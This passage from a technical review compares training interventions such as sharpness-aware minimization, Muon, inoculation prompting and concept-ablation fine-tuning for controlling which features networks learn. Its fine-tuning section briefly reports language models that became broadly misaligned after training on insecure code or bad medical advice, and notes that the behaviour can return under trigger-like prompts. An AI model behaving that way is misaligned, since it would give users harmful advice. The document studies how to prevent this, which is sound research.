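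The thesis tested this on images that joined a digit and a vehicle, each of which predicted the label perfectly. In the first round, swapping the digit changed nearly every answer and swapping the vehicle changed almost none. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 60% of images. Muon alone did not make the network use the vehicle.

Each round took 2,000 epochs, and ordinary validation accuracy fell as the network moved to harder features. The benefit did not carry over to larger image classifiers. On a related task with unfamiliar data, features from a group of networks trained this way gave 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for a group that differed only in random seed. A network can still learn a feature after one direction is blocked if it can represent that feature along another direction.

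### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Each step first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖).

This takes two gradient calculations per step, so it roughly doubles the cost of training.

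Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that the first move, which raises the loss, also balances features. Suppose an example has an easy feature of size 3 and a hard one of size 1 in the last layer, both on the correct side and both with an output weight of 1. With ρ = 0.5, the move reduces the output weights to about 0.53 and 0.84. The output weights scale the updates to the earlier layers, so the hard feature's learning rate rises by 60% relative to the easy feature's. The move also makes examples that the hard feature does not yet fit contribute more to training. In an artificial task, imitating both effects without the sharpness-aware step reproduced its whole benefit.

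On real images, the team measured features by fitting a linear classifier to the last layer, using data in which the features were unrelated. On CelebA, sharpness-aware training reduced the error for the harder feature from 20.9% to 15.1% and for the easier one from 10.9% to 8.7%. On Waterbirds, the error fell from 21.8% to 19.7% for the harder feature and from 11.7% to 7.8% for the easier one.

The harder feature was gender in CelebA and the background in Waterbirds, which are the usual shortcuts in these tasks. Sharpness-aware training therefore improved the representation of both the shortcut and the stable feature. This is useful before retraining the last layer on balanced data, but it doesn't show that the original network would rely on the stable feature when the two features conflict.

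The extra computation may be avoidable. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained image classifiers with ordinary gradient descent and switched to sharpness-aware minimization near the end. For one network on CIFAR-10, using the method for only the last one to five of 200 epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout. On several datasets and architectures, the two approaches reached about equally flat solutions. Using the method only early in training had little effect.

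In their analysis, the weights quickly leave the sharp minimum after the switch and settle at a flatter one in the same valley. Whether this can change the solution depends on which solutions the valley contains. In the two-layer diagonal network with squared loss, the loss is zero along the curved path from the shortcut-only solution to the stable-only one, and the sharpness falls steadily from 6 to 2. Moving towards flatter weights there would favour the stable feature, but it would favour the shortcut if the stable feature had the larger input.

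The BERT runs that handled word order differently lay in separate basins, so switching optimizers late in training would probably not turn one kind into the other if the network stays in the same basin. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the optimizer used late in training affects the final solution's properties more than the one used earlier. That may hold for flatness, but Tsilivis and colleagues found that switching to coordinate descent after a network had fitted its data barely improved accuracy. Late sharpness-aware training takes little enough compute to be worth trying, provided the analyst tests it on conflict examples and not just on more images from the training source.

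### Steering fine-tuning

A KL penalty can keep a fine-tuned language model close to its original behaviour, but it can also block useful learning. Two other methods are meant to control what the model learns from the examples. Inoculation prompting changes the data, and concept-ablation fine-tuning changes the model's internal representation. Neither involves calculating a margin or measuring the loss surface, so they use little endpoint theory.

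**Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, such as "write insecure code", to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. The instruction already makes the training answers more likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

In the earlier example of bad medical advice, the features had size 3 for "advice" and 1 for "medicine". If the instruction adds a third feature of size 3, the smallest weights that raise the training score by 1 have less effect when the instruction is absent. They raise the score by 0.53 on medical questions, down from 1, and by 0.47 on other questions, down from 0.9. If the original model follows the instruction well enough to supply half of the required rise, these increases halve.

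In Betley's experiments, training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user had asked for insecure code, which supports this idea. The team included this version as a control, so the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any particular prompt.

After training with this method, a model can still show the unwanted behaviour when given the instruction. In the example above, adding the instruction to a new medical question restores the full rise of 1. As with the models in *Conditional misalignment*, prompts that resemble the training data could also bring the behaviour back, so an analyst should also test prompts similar to the inoculation.

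**Concept-ablation fine-tuning** removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations while it trains. If d is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, each activation h becomes

h − (h·d)d.

Training cannot use that direction to lower the loss, so the model has to fit the examples another way. After training, the model runs without the removal. In the two-feature example, removing the shortcut direction turns the training example (3, 1) into (0, 1), and the model learns to use only the stable feature. If the chosen direction points along (3, 1) instead, the removal turns the example into (0, 0) and the model learns nothing.

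In Nadaf's experiment with a Qwen model, removing the reckless-speaker directions eliminated broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the advice in its training data. If that advice had been a useful skill, the intervention would have kept the model from learning it. The analyst therefore needs to test for the intended behaviour as well as the unwanted one.

### Interventions and tests

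Each test below needs conflict examples that were not used for training or for choosing the settings. Comparing several seeds at similar training accuracy helps separate the effect of an intervention from ordinary variation between seeds and from the effect of the network learning less.

| Intervention | What it changes | When it helped | When it hurt or failed | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
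| Conflict examples | Training data | CoinRun, with the coin moved in 2% of levels | Joined digits and photographs, where 5% was too few | Reverse the shortcut in new examples; also test it absent |
| Margin-control loss | Preferred size of the scores | Waterbirds and CelebA | Little help when the stable feature is noisy | Compare several penalty strengths |
| Weight decay | Size of the weights | Modular addition | Can suppress a weak but useful feature | Test several checkpoints |
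| Last-layer retraining | Output layer | Held-out data more balanced than the training data | Held-out data with the same imbalance | Score every combination of label and shortcut |
| Adam instead of gradient descent | Balance between features | Coloured patch; MultiNLI | Faint pixel | Vary the shortcut's strength |
| Muon instead of gradient descent | Balance between features | Bright pixel | Faint pixel; unseen steps in the cycle task | Vary the shortcut's strength; test unseen combinations |
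| Blocking earlier directions | Directions open to the weights | Small network on digits and vehicles | No clear gain in larger classifiers | Swap each feature separately |
| Sharpness-aware training | Flatness and balance between features | Feature quality on CelebA and Waterbirds | Can strengthen the shortcut too | Test the network's own answers as well as its features |
| KL penalty | Distance from the original model | Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | Tasks that contradict the original model's behaviour | Measure log-probabilities on other subjects |
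| Inoculation prompting | Training prompts | Insecure code that the user had requested | May leave the behaviour tied to the instruction | Test with no instruction and with similar ones |
| Concept-ablation fine-tuning | Internal activations | Broad misalignment in a Qwen model | Also removed the trained behaviour | Turn the removal off, then test the wanted and unwanted behaviour |
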